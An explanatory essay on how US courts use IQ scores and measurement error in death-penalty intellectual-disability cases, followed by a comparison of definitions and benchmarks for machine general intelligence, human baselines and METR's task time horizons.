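American courts have had to decide how far the law can rely on an IQ score in death penalty cases. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment forbids executing people with an intellectual disability. The Court reasoned that such people are less to blame for their crimes because they find it harder to reason, learn from experience and control their impulses. Clinicians use three criteria to diagnose the disability: intellectual functioning well below average, serious difficulty with everyday skills such as communication and self-care, and onset before the age of 18. The Court left the states to decide how to identify who qualifies.

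Florida's statute required a score at least two standard deviations below the mean. IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 15, so the limit was 70. About 2.3 per cent of people score 70 or lower. Legislative staff told lawmakers considering the bill that the limit could extend to 75, but Florida's supreme court later read 70 as a strict cut-off, so a prisoner who scored 71 could not present any other evidence of disability.

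Florida sentenced Freddie Lee Hall to death for a 1978 murder. He had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years, with scores from 60 to 80. The sentencing court excluded the two scores below 70 on evidentiary grounds, which left 71 as his lowest. Hall's teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, and his trial lawyer said his mental level was at best that of the lawyer's four-year-old daughter, but under Florida's rule the score of 71 made this evidence irrelevant.

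In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), five of the nine justices found the rule unconstitutional. They had two objections. Florida treated the score as final when clinicians would look at other evidence, and it ignored the fact that the score is imprecise. People's results vary with their health on the day, practice on earlier tests and lucky guesses. The *standard error of measurement* describes how large this variation is, and it depends on the test's reliability, r:

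standard error = 15 × √(1 − r)

A reliability of 0.972 is excellent for a psychological test, but it still leaves a standard error of about 2.5 points. For a score of 71, the justices' example, one standard error either side gives a range of 68.5 to 73.5 with 68 per cent confidence, and two give 66 to 76 with 95 per cent confidence.

A man who scored 71 may have a "true" score of 70 or less, meaning the average he would get if he could take the test endlessly without learning from it. If errors follow a bell curve and we know nothing else, the chance of this is about 34 per cent, because 70 is 0.4 standard errors below his score. But most people score near 100, so somebody with a very low score has more often been unlucky than lucky, and allowing for this reduces the chance to about 23 per cent. If we also knew that his teachers had identified him as disabled, the chance would rise again.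 Florida's rule treated the chance as zero in every case.

The Supreme Court kept both the test and the number 70. The majority accepted that Florida's statute could be constitutional as written if courts read each score as a range. If the range reaches 70, the defendant must be able to present evidence of how he copes with ordinary life. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the Court applied this rule to a man with a score of 74, because the range around his score went down to 69.

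Some states allowed for error more simply, by using a fixed line at 75 or higher, which Hall's lawyers did not challenge. A line at 75 needs no extra hearing for people who score just above 70, but about 4.8 per cent of people score 75 or lower, twice as many as score 70 or lower. More defendants would therefore meet the first criterion without being disabled. Wrongly sparing one of them keeps a murderer in prison who could lawfully have been executed, which is a less serious error than executing someone the Constitution protects.

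Neither remedy deals with errors that push everyone's scores in the same direction. At Flynn's rate of 3 points a decade, a test with norms twenty years out of date would give 76 to someone who would score 70 on a new one, putting him above even the line at 75. Some American courts adjust scores for this, and others refuse.

### Five scores for one man

Most defendants who raise an *Atkins* claim have taken more than one test. Joseph Smith, who killed a man during a robbery in Alabama in 1997, had taken five, with scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. All are above 70, but the lowest has a standard error of 3, so its range starts at 69. A federal judge called it a close case, considered evidence about Smith's life and found him intellectually disabled. An appeals court upheld the decision.

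Alabama appealed to the Supreme Court, which agreed to consider whether and how courts may weigh several scores together. In May 2026, the justices dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith*, without answering that question, which left the ruling in Smith's favour in place. The vote was 5–4, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual Disability Geography and a Life or Death Decision* (2026), and the question stays with the states. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) also describes it as unresolved.

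Alabama's lawyers had suggested several methods, including taking the average of Smith's scores (74.6), the median (74) or the highest (78), all of which would put him above the line. The appeals court had at first seemed to rely on the bottom of the range around his lowest score, which would put him below it. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the dissenters, objected that someone with eleven scores between the 80s and 100 and a single 71 would then meet the IQ requirement for disability. He was right, because each additional test a defendant takes makes a rule based on the lowest score easier to satisfy and one based on the highest score harder.

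Alito thought the most rigorous method was a composite score, which combines the results into one. It is lower than the average when all the scores are low, because doing badly on five tests is rarer than doing badly on one. Nobody calculated a composite for Smith, but a rough version is easy to work out. His scores are 25, 26, 28, 22 and 26 points below the mean, or 127 in total. If every pair of tests correlates at ρ, then:

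composite = 100 − 127 ÷ √(5 + 20ρ)

If Smith's tests correlate at 0.8, his composite score is 72.3, and with a standard error of 3 on each test, the 95 per cent range starts at about 69.4. If they correlate at 0.9, the composite is 73.5 and the range starts at about 70.7. Alito would let courts reject a claim on IQ alone unless the range extends down to 70, so the outcome of Smith's case could depend on whether an expert put the correlation at 0.8 or 0.9.

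The justices also disagree about whether scores tend to be too high or too low. Alito cites clinical literature that treats higher scores as more trustworthy, because tiredness, anxiety or lack of effort can lower a score while nothing can raise it. But practice and lucky guesses can raise one, as the majority noted in *Hall*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who supported the dismissal, quotes a professional association's argument that regression to the mean makes Smith's true score likely to be even further from 100. Regression to the mean has the opposite effect, since a very low score is more often followed by one closer to 100. The composite better supports the association's conclusion.

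### A condition or a number?

The deeper disagreement in *Hamm* is over whether an IQ score defines intellectual functioning or is only evidence of it. Alabama's courts define the first criterion as "significantly subaverage intellectual functioning (an IQ of 70 or below)". Alito reads the words in brackets as the definition. On that reading, the only question is Smith's true IQ, and his difficulties with buying groceries and keeping a bank account can't help to answer it. Sotomayor treats IQ as only the main indicator of intellectual functioning, and repeats a phrase from *Hall* that "[i]ntellectual disability is a condition, not a number". On this view, those difficulties are evidence too, and so is his ability to read at the level of a sixteen- or seventeen-year-old, which counts against his claim.

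The clinical evidence favours Sotomayor. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual calls IQ scores insufficient as the sole basis for a diagnosis, and the American Psychological Association told the Court that a clinician could reasonably find that Smith met the first criterion. But Alito's best argument is that without a firm role for IQ, the outcome in court will depend on which expert the judge believes, as the judge in Smith's case said it largely did. Before *Atkins*, juries weighed each defendant's disability case by case, and the decision was meant to replace this with a general rule.

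A fixed method would narrow what experts can argue about and make it easier for an appeals court to spot a mistake, but it would still depend on experts. Somebody has to decide which tests were valid and how strongly they correlate, and one of the methods Alito accepts is an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. Sotomayor replies that no legislature or appeals court seems to have adopted such a method, and that the Court had no evidence from Smith's trial about which one is best. That is a good reason not to choose one in his case, but a legislature could still choose one after hearing from psychologists.

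Letting experts use their judgement also raises the question of who has to follow it. In Texas, experts for both the defence and the state concluded that Victor Saldaño was ineligible for execution because of his intellectual disability. The US Supreme Court refused to hear his case in June 2026 (Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case in capital case*), and Texas will probably execute him anyway.

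## What do definitions of general intelligence in machines measure, and do they agree?

Definitions of general intelligence in machines differ in what they measure. Some measure the rewards a system could win in every possible environment. Others measure the share of people it outperforms, how efficiently it learns, or how much paid work it could take over.

### A sum over every possible world

The most abstract definition comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they went through definitions from psychologists and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

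Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent, π, is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment, μ, such as a game of chess or a bet on two coins, sends the agent observations and rewards. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in a given environment. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

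In Legg and Hutter's measure, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. They wanted the measure to favour agents that prefer simple explanations, as IQ tests favour people who do. If a test shows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although a polynomial can fit all four numbers and continue with 58.

The formula does measure breadth to some extent. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score because it can earn rewards in only one fairly complex environment. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher because it can learn easy patterns in almost any environment.

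Nobody can calculate the score, though. To be sure you have found the shortest program for an environment, you would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those may run forever, and there is no general method for telling which, so we can only approximate K.

A program's length also depends on its programming language, or more strictly on the *reference machine* that runs it. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. This is harmless for many purposes, but K is an exponent here, so a shift of 20 bits changes an environment's weight about a millionfold. You could choose a machine on which the shortest program describes an environment that rewards an agent for always pressing "left" and gives no reward once it does anything else. An agent that can only press "left" would then get close to the top score.

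Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any computable behaviour can score close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. Under another, the agent that is perfect by Legg and Hutter's original standard can score close to the minimum. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter helped create, is "entirely subjective". These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to pick a natural one. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although nearly all environments are more complex.

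Every measure of generality needs some weighting of tasks, even if its inventors don't write it down. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "this system is general" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up and what resources the system may use. Majumdar also proves that a system can satisfy a definition of AGI and then fail it after an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks. But if a rule uses an average score, a small change matters only for a system that was already close to the threshold. Moving 1 per cent of the weight to tasks that the system always fails lowers its average by at most one percentage point.

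### Where would a machine rank among people?

In 2023 Legg, Meredith Ringel Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a more practical scheme in *Levels of AGI*, which classifies systems by performance and breadth. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. "Emerging", the lowest level, means as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. Each level has a narrow and a general version. Deep Blue, for example, is a narrow Virtuoso. The paper classed the chatbots of the time as Emerging AGI.

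The scheme has levels but no test, and an evaluator would still have to decide which tasks to use. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, went some way towards filling this gap for Google DeepMind, with Legg again among the authors. They list ten mental faculties:

- perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions
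- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning
- problem solving and social cognition

An evaluator would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and a large, representative sample of adults, then report the percentage of adults the system beats on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues don't combine these percentages into one score. They say that a system below the human median on even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses", and that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

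Few people would beat the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. They are related, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed bell curves, only about one person in eleven would. By this standard most people have significant cognitive weaknesses, so a system that passed would be well above the level of a typical person.

The framework is still a plan. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and are working with academics on new tests.

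### What does 57 per cent of an AGI look like?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers the definition closest to an IQ test, and AI systems have already been scored on it. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over decades from correlations between people's test scores, and which most modern IQ tests follow. Ten domains count for 10 per cent each, and a total of 100 per cent is AGI.

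| Domain (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

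These scores are out of date. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, but Hendrycks and colleagues' project website lists only these two.

GPT-5 scored zero on storing new information from experience. One sample question is "You met this person yesterday, what was her name?", and another is about a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the deficit to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the context every time someone uses it.

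GPT-5's total score of 57 per cent is the average of its scores in ten domains: 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. But Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest part. Taken literally, that comparison would make the lowest domain score the overall score, and both GPT-5 and GPT-4 would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead for this reason, and recommend publishing all the domain scores with it.

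Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise that uses a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how far high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches −∞ only the lowest counts. If a system scored 90 and 10 in just two domains, the result would be 50 at p = 1, 30 at p = 0 (where the formula becomes the geometric mean) and 18 at p = −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This reduces GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5's from 58 per cent (Fourati's figure for the plain average) to 24 per cent.

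When p is zero or below, a single score of zero would make the overall result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant. The result then depends heavily on whether a score is zero or slightly above it. By the same formula, if a grader had scored GPT-5 at 1 per cent for memory storage instead of zero, its overall score would have risen from 24 to about 36, while the plain average would have risen by a tenth of a point. That is a lot of weight to put on one judgement, especially as Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders' scores to differ.

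The dispute over averages does not affect their definition of AGI, because the plain average, Fourati's measure and the weakest domain's score all reach 100 per cent only when every domain does. It would matter if a legislator set a lower threshold. With a plain average and a threshold of 80 per cent, a system that scored 100 per cent in eight domains and zero in two would count as AGI.

If the total is only an index, as an IQ score may be, the right weights depend on how the total will be used. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other choices are also reasonable. A regulator worried about cyberattacks, for example, might care far more about reasoning than about a sense of rhythm.

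Hendrycks and colleagues also differ from Burnell and colleagues over what to test. Developers often make up for a model's poor memory by giving it very long documents to read or letting it search a store of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, although they admit that this is like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent. A model that relies on searching its notes might therefore fail the first group's memory test but pass the second's.

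### How quickly can it learn?

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued against measuring skill itself, because a program can become good at chess by playing millions of games, and its skill at chess is little evidence of how it would cope with a game nobody had prepared it for. He designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this efficiency. In the original version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

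People find these puzzles fairly easy. Two people who tried the private tasks in the first version scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition based on the tests. For the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public solved each task. Every task can therefore be solved without training, but one person might not be able to solve them all.

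ARC-AGI-2 was much harder for AI systems at first. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results published on 4 December 2026, four teams scored above 85 per cent and the best reached 91.25. Competition entries have to run offline, and systems without that restriction reached high scores sooner. When the third version of ARC-AGI came out in March, the news site The Decoder was already describing the first two as effectively saturated.

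That third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games with no instructions. A player must discover both the goal and how to reach it, and scores higher for using fewer actions. Chollet (2026) reported at its launch that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the standard test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that once the leading models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

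A model's score depends heavily on its *harness*, the software that controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but did badly at these puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changing two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and compressed its history when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

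NVIDIA (2026) raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30 to 100 per cent by running the model in NVIDIA's own agent system. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent when ARC Prize tested it with an adapter for OpenAI's own setup. If a law had set a threshold of 85 per cent, the same model would have been above or below it depending on who configured the test.

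Chollet has never treated a pass on any one version of his test as proof of AGI. In 2024 he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is a sensible research programme that gives test designers a reason to replace each version once machines master it. But a legislator could not easily use it, because it has no fixed line, and repeated failure to find such a task might only mean that the designers had run out of ideas.

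### What if the unit is a day's work?

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because the effect on jobs is one of the main reasons people care whether AGI arrives.

OpenAI's definition is hard to check because somebody would have to decide which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed and whether cost matters. OpenAI's test of professional tasks, GDPval, could supply some of the evidence. But EconoTimes points out that the company reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves open whether the model meets the definition.

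Economic value is also a poor guide to mental ability. A system might replace a worker because it is cheaper, without matching the worker's mental ability. Hendrycks and colleagues object similarly to a reported definition of AGI as AI that can earn $100 billion in profit, noting that the iPhone has also earned billions without being generally intelligent.

Small changes in wording can move forecasts by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. They gave the same odds for full automation of labour by 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. The researchers seem to have pictured different things when they read "task" and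 "job".

### Has AGI already arrived?

Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher in business innovation in Mexico, used several definitions of AGI to judge the claim that current AI systems already qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim summarises a common argument, though nobody had made it in exactly those words. The evidence came from sources published in 2024 and 2025.

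| Type of definition | What it counts | Are these systems AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Beating people at chosen tasks | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Taking over human work | Unclear without labour-market evidence |
| Levels of AGI | Rank among people, and breadth | No, only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | The full range of human mental abilities | No, because of gaps such as memory |
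| Skill acquisition | Learning efficiently on new tasks | No, with 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 |

Some researchers would decline to answer. They think that calling something intelligent partly means judging which abilities are worth having, so more evidence about AI systems won't produce agreement.

Aguilera Briones also gives a good explanation of why the claim sounds convincing. Its reference to a well-educated adult suggests the demanding psychometric standard, but the claim is judged only on individual tasks, which the person making it can choose. Aguilera Briones selected and applied the definitions in the table alone, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other evaluators would agree. At least one verdict is also out of date, since the ARC-AGI-2 score has risen from 24 per cent to 91.

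The best-known argument that machines already have general intelligence appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that general intelligence requires sufficient breadth and depth of ability, and that today's large language models have both. In their view, a machine doesn't have to be infallible or master every subject, because we don't expect that of people before we call them intelligent. It also doesn't have to think as we do. Their evidence included a Turing test in which judges chatted with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time.

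An opponent can accept all of this evidence and still point to the zero for memory storage. A well-educated adult who couldn't remember anything from yesterday would be seriously ill, but wouldn't necessarily lack general intelligence. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most kinds of new long-term memory after brain surgery in 1953, and two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, which is above average. His case supports Chen and his co-authors on what "intelligence" means. But Molaison needed looking after for the rest of his life, and an employer who wanted to replace a member of staff would care more about that than about his IQ.

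Another reply, based on Chollet's ideas, is that the models learned many skills through an enormous amount of training and would struggle with anything really new. This argument was strong in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. It is much weaker now that several systems have scored at or near 100 per cent with a suitable harness. The objection about memory is harder to assess, because Hendrycks and colleagues have not published scores for newer models.

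People who say AGI has already arrived sometimes accuse those who favor stricter definitions of changing the criteria so that no system could qualify, however useful it became. Aguilera Briones replies that the dispute is about which definition should have authority, and that people should argue it openly and declare any interest they have in the answer. That seems right, because a company that would gain from an early announcement of AGI will find the task-performance definition attractive whether or not it is the best one.

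### One quantity or several?

Aguilera Briones compares the definitions from Google DeepMind, Hendrycks and Chollet and writes that they are "three quantities" rather than estimates of the same thing.

Measures that give different results can still track the same property. The mercury, alcohol and water thermometers of the eighteenth century gave different readings, yet physicists were right to think that all of them were related to temperature. AI measures also tend to move together. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on both the plain average and Fourati's stricter measure, and researchers have found a general factor in benchmark scores. For someone who wants to know whether AI is becoming more capable, the choice of measure may not matter much.

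For a threshold, definitions must agree on a level as well as a direction. Those thermometers gave the same readings at the freezing and boiling points of water, but AI definitions have no such shared points. A full score means matching a highly proficient educated adult for Hendrycks and colleagues, and solving unfamiliar games as efficiently as people for ARC-AGI-3, while the Charter's line is at "most" valuable work. Good results on one kind of task also don't guarantee good results on another. GPT-5.6 Sol solved a famous mathematical problem but got stuck on the second level of a puzzle game.

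For setting a threshold, then, these definitions measure different quantities. AI systems may eventually satisfy all of them, and the argument about when AGI arrived would then be mainly of historical interest. But a law or contract that mentions AGI would have to work in the years between systems meeting the first definition and meeting the last, when its effect would depend on which definition the drafters had chosen.

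## Which humans, and which tasks, does "human-level" refer to?

A drafter who gave up on defining AGI might write "human-level" instead, which at least offers something to compare an AI system with. But people differ a great deal, and "human" could mean any adult, a well-educated adult, the median member of a profession, the best expert alive or a whole organisation. The drafter would have to specify which, along with the tasks, the tools and time allowed, the human participants' pay, and whether the AI system must be cheaper as well as good enough.

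Suppose someone hides 20 errors in a small company's accounts, then asks people and an AI system to find them. The figures here are invented:

| | Errors found | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 4 | 3 hours | $60 |
| Median graduate | 7 | 3 hours | $90 |
| Median accountant | 16 | 2 hours | $120 |
| Best accountant available | 19 | 2 hours | $400 |
| AI system | 11 | 5 minutes | $2 |

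The AI system does better than the median adult but worse than the median accountant, and it costs far less than either. An accounting firm would be harder to beat than its typical employee. If two median accountants checked the accounts separately and their oversights were unrelated, the second would catch about four-fifths of the errors the first missed, so together they would find about 19 errors.

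Changing the conditions can reverse the result. The median adult might find 12 errors and overtake the AI system if given software that flags incorrect sums. With a half-hour limit, the median accountant might find only 8 and fall behind it. A bonus for each error found would probably make the human participants try harder.

The people being tested might also be allowed to use AI. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, argue for "centaur evaluations", which test people and AI working together. Such a test could help an employer decide whether to buy an AI system, but it can't set a fixed human level, because people's scores would rise with each new model.

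The right comparison depends on the purpose of the rule. If legislators worry that accountants will lose their jobs, they should compare the system with the median accountant, and the system's cost matters a great deal. If they worry that AI will let amateurs do something dangerous that used to take an expert, they need to know how much better amateurs do with the system than without it.

### How many people make a baseline?

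A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the test given to the AI system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, recommends that developers disclose the number of participants in a baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the resources they had, their results, and any differences between their test and the AI's. It also recommends that developers without a human baseline explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

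Researchers often leave out such details. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviews how researchers use human judges to assess long texts written by AI. It covers 284 papers by hand and more than 1,800 others with the help of a language model, and finds widespread gaps in what the papers disclosed, including who the judges were. These judges marked an AI's work rather than taking the same test, so the review doesn't measure how common the problem is in human baselines. But readers would have the same trouble interpreting a human baseline without knowing who took part.

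A small group of participants can easily be unrepresentative. If a developer tests four accountants picked at random, there is a one in eight chance that all four are better than the median accountant or all four are worse. With ten accountants, the chance falls to one in 512.

High percentiles require testing many more people. A developer would have to test 29 members of a profession to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the top tenth. For the top hundredth, where *Levels of AGI* puts its "Virtuoso" level, it would have to test 299. These figures assume a random sample, but people who volunteer for a long and difficult test are unlikely to be representative of their profession.

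### How METR turns human time into a scale

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares them with people by how long tasks take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes about three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

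METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them as they attempted the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the length would be two hours. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

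Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times. The researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to relate its chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's *time horizon*, and β describes how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50 per cent, so the time horizon is the task length at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes.

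A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the system can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### What changes at 80 per cent?

An 80 per cent chance of success means odds of four to one. With natural logarithms, the formula then gives:

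80% horizon = h ÷ 4^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 per cent horizons of the systems they tested were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizons. METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, as *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted when the model came out. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8, and the same curve would put GPT-5's 99 per cent horizon at roughly half a minute. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

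An employer who can't check a system's work might need 99 per cent reliability, while a criminal might accept 50 per cent and try again after a failure. But trying again helps less than a 50 per cent success rate suggests. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so repeated attempts would help only on the remaining third.

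### Why some people prefer this scale

A score of 60 per cent on a test means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions, but most people have some idea of what a colleague can do in two hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calls METR's framework the most useful for making test results intuitive. Cotra works at METR, but outsiders have praised the approach too. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for very different tasks, and takes the clear trend in the results as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

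The main alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that the index can draw on more tests because it isn't tied to an outside measure such as human time, but its scores are harder to interpret.

The trend also holds up well. Kwa and colleagues estimated that time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with an error range of 166 to 240 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the calculations to allow for uncertainty about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. This makes sense, because an error that doubled every human time would double every horizon and leave the rate of growth unchanged.

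The horizons are less certain than the trend, and a threshold depends on them more. ErnestScribbler found that people's times on the same task vary widely, and that a systematic error as large as this variation would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. METR also leaves people's failed attempts out of its average, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

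METR's figures also depend on which people it times. It usually times people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or new employee. On a small set of problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A repair that took a contractor three hours would therefore have taken a maintainer between 10 and 36 minutes. The AI systems did about as well as METR would have predicted from the contractors' times, and worse than it would have predicted from the maintainers' times. A law that set its threshold at "a day's work" would have to specify whether it meant a day's work for a newcomer or for someone who already knows the project.

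### Objections to the choice of tasks

METR's tasks come mainly from fields in which AI systems are strong. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed in length, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. AI systems fail at some spatial and physical puzzles that people solve in seconds, and machines can quickly do some jobs that would take a person an extremely long time. Two systems with the same horizon on METR's tasks might therefore differ widely in what else they can do.

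Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty even within METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AI systems. Extending a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they recommend publishing horizons alongside charts of how human time relates to difficulty.

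Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks, even after the researchers accounted for task length, but performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy tasks.

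The gap may be much larger inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI systems doing real work for their own staff. At an 80 per cent success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Some of the gap may come from converting Epoch Capabilities Index scores into Naam's METR-style estimates. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own staff would take, the difference between insiders and contractors could also account for much of it. Even so, a regulator who expected a model with a one-day horizon on METR's tasks to complete a day's work in a real office would probably be disappointed.

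### Running out of tasks and people

METR's scale has become less precise as AI systems have improved, because there are few very long tasks and METR has more often had to guess how long people would take on them. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra gives the 95 per cent range as 5.3 to 66 hours. If a system completes nearly every task, METR can't tell from the data whether its horizon is just beyond the longest task or far beyond it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

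Choices about the analysis also matter more for recent models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but changed those of earlier models less. But when METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error.

In November 2026, METR published a new version with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on abilities that bear on automating AI research, and the rest of the title adds that these "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a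 person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

At that rate, horizons would double five times in 18 months, from one week to 32 weeks. If a legislature took 18 months to bring a one-week threshold into force, the leading models could have passed it long before then.

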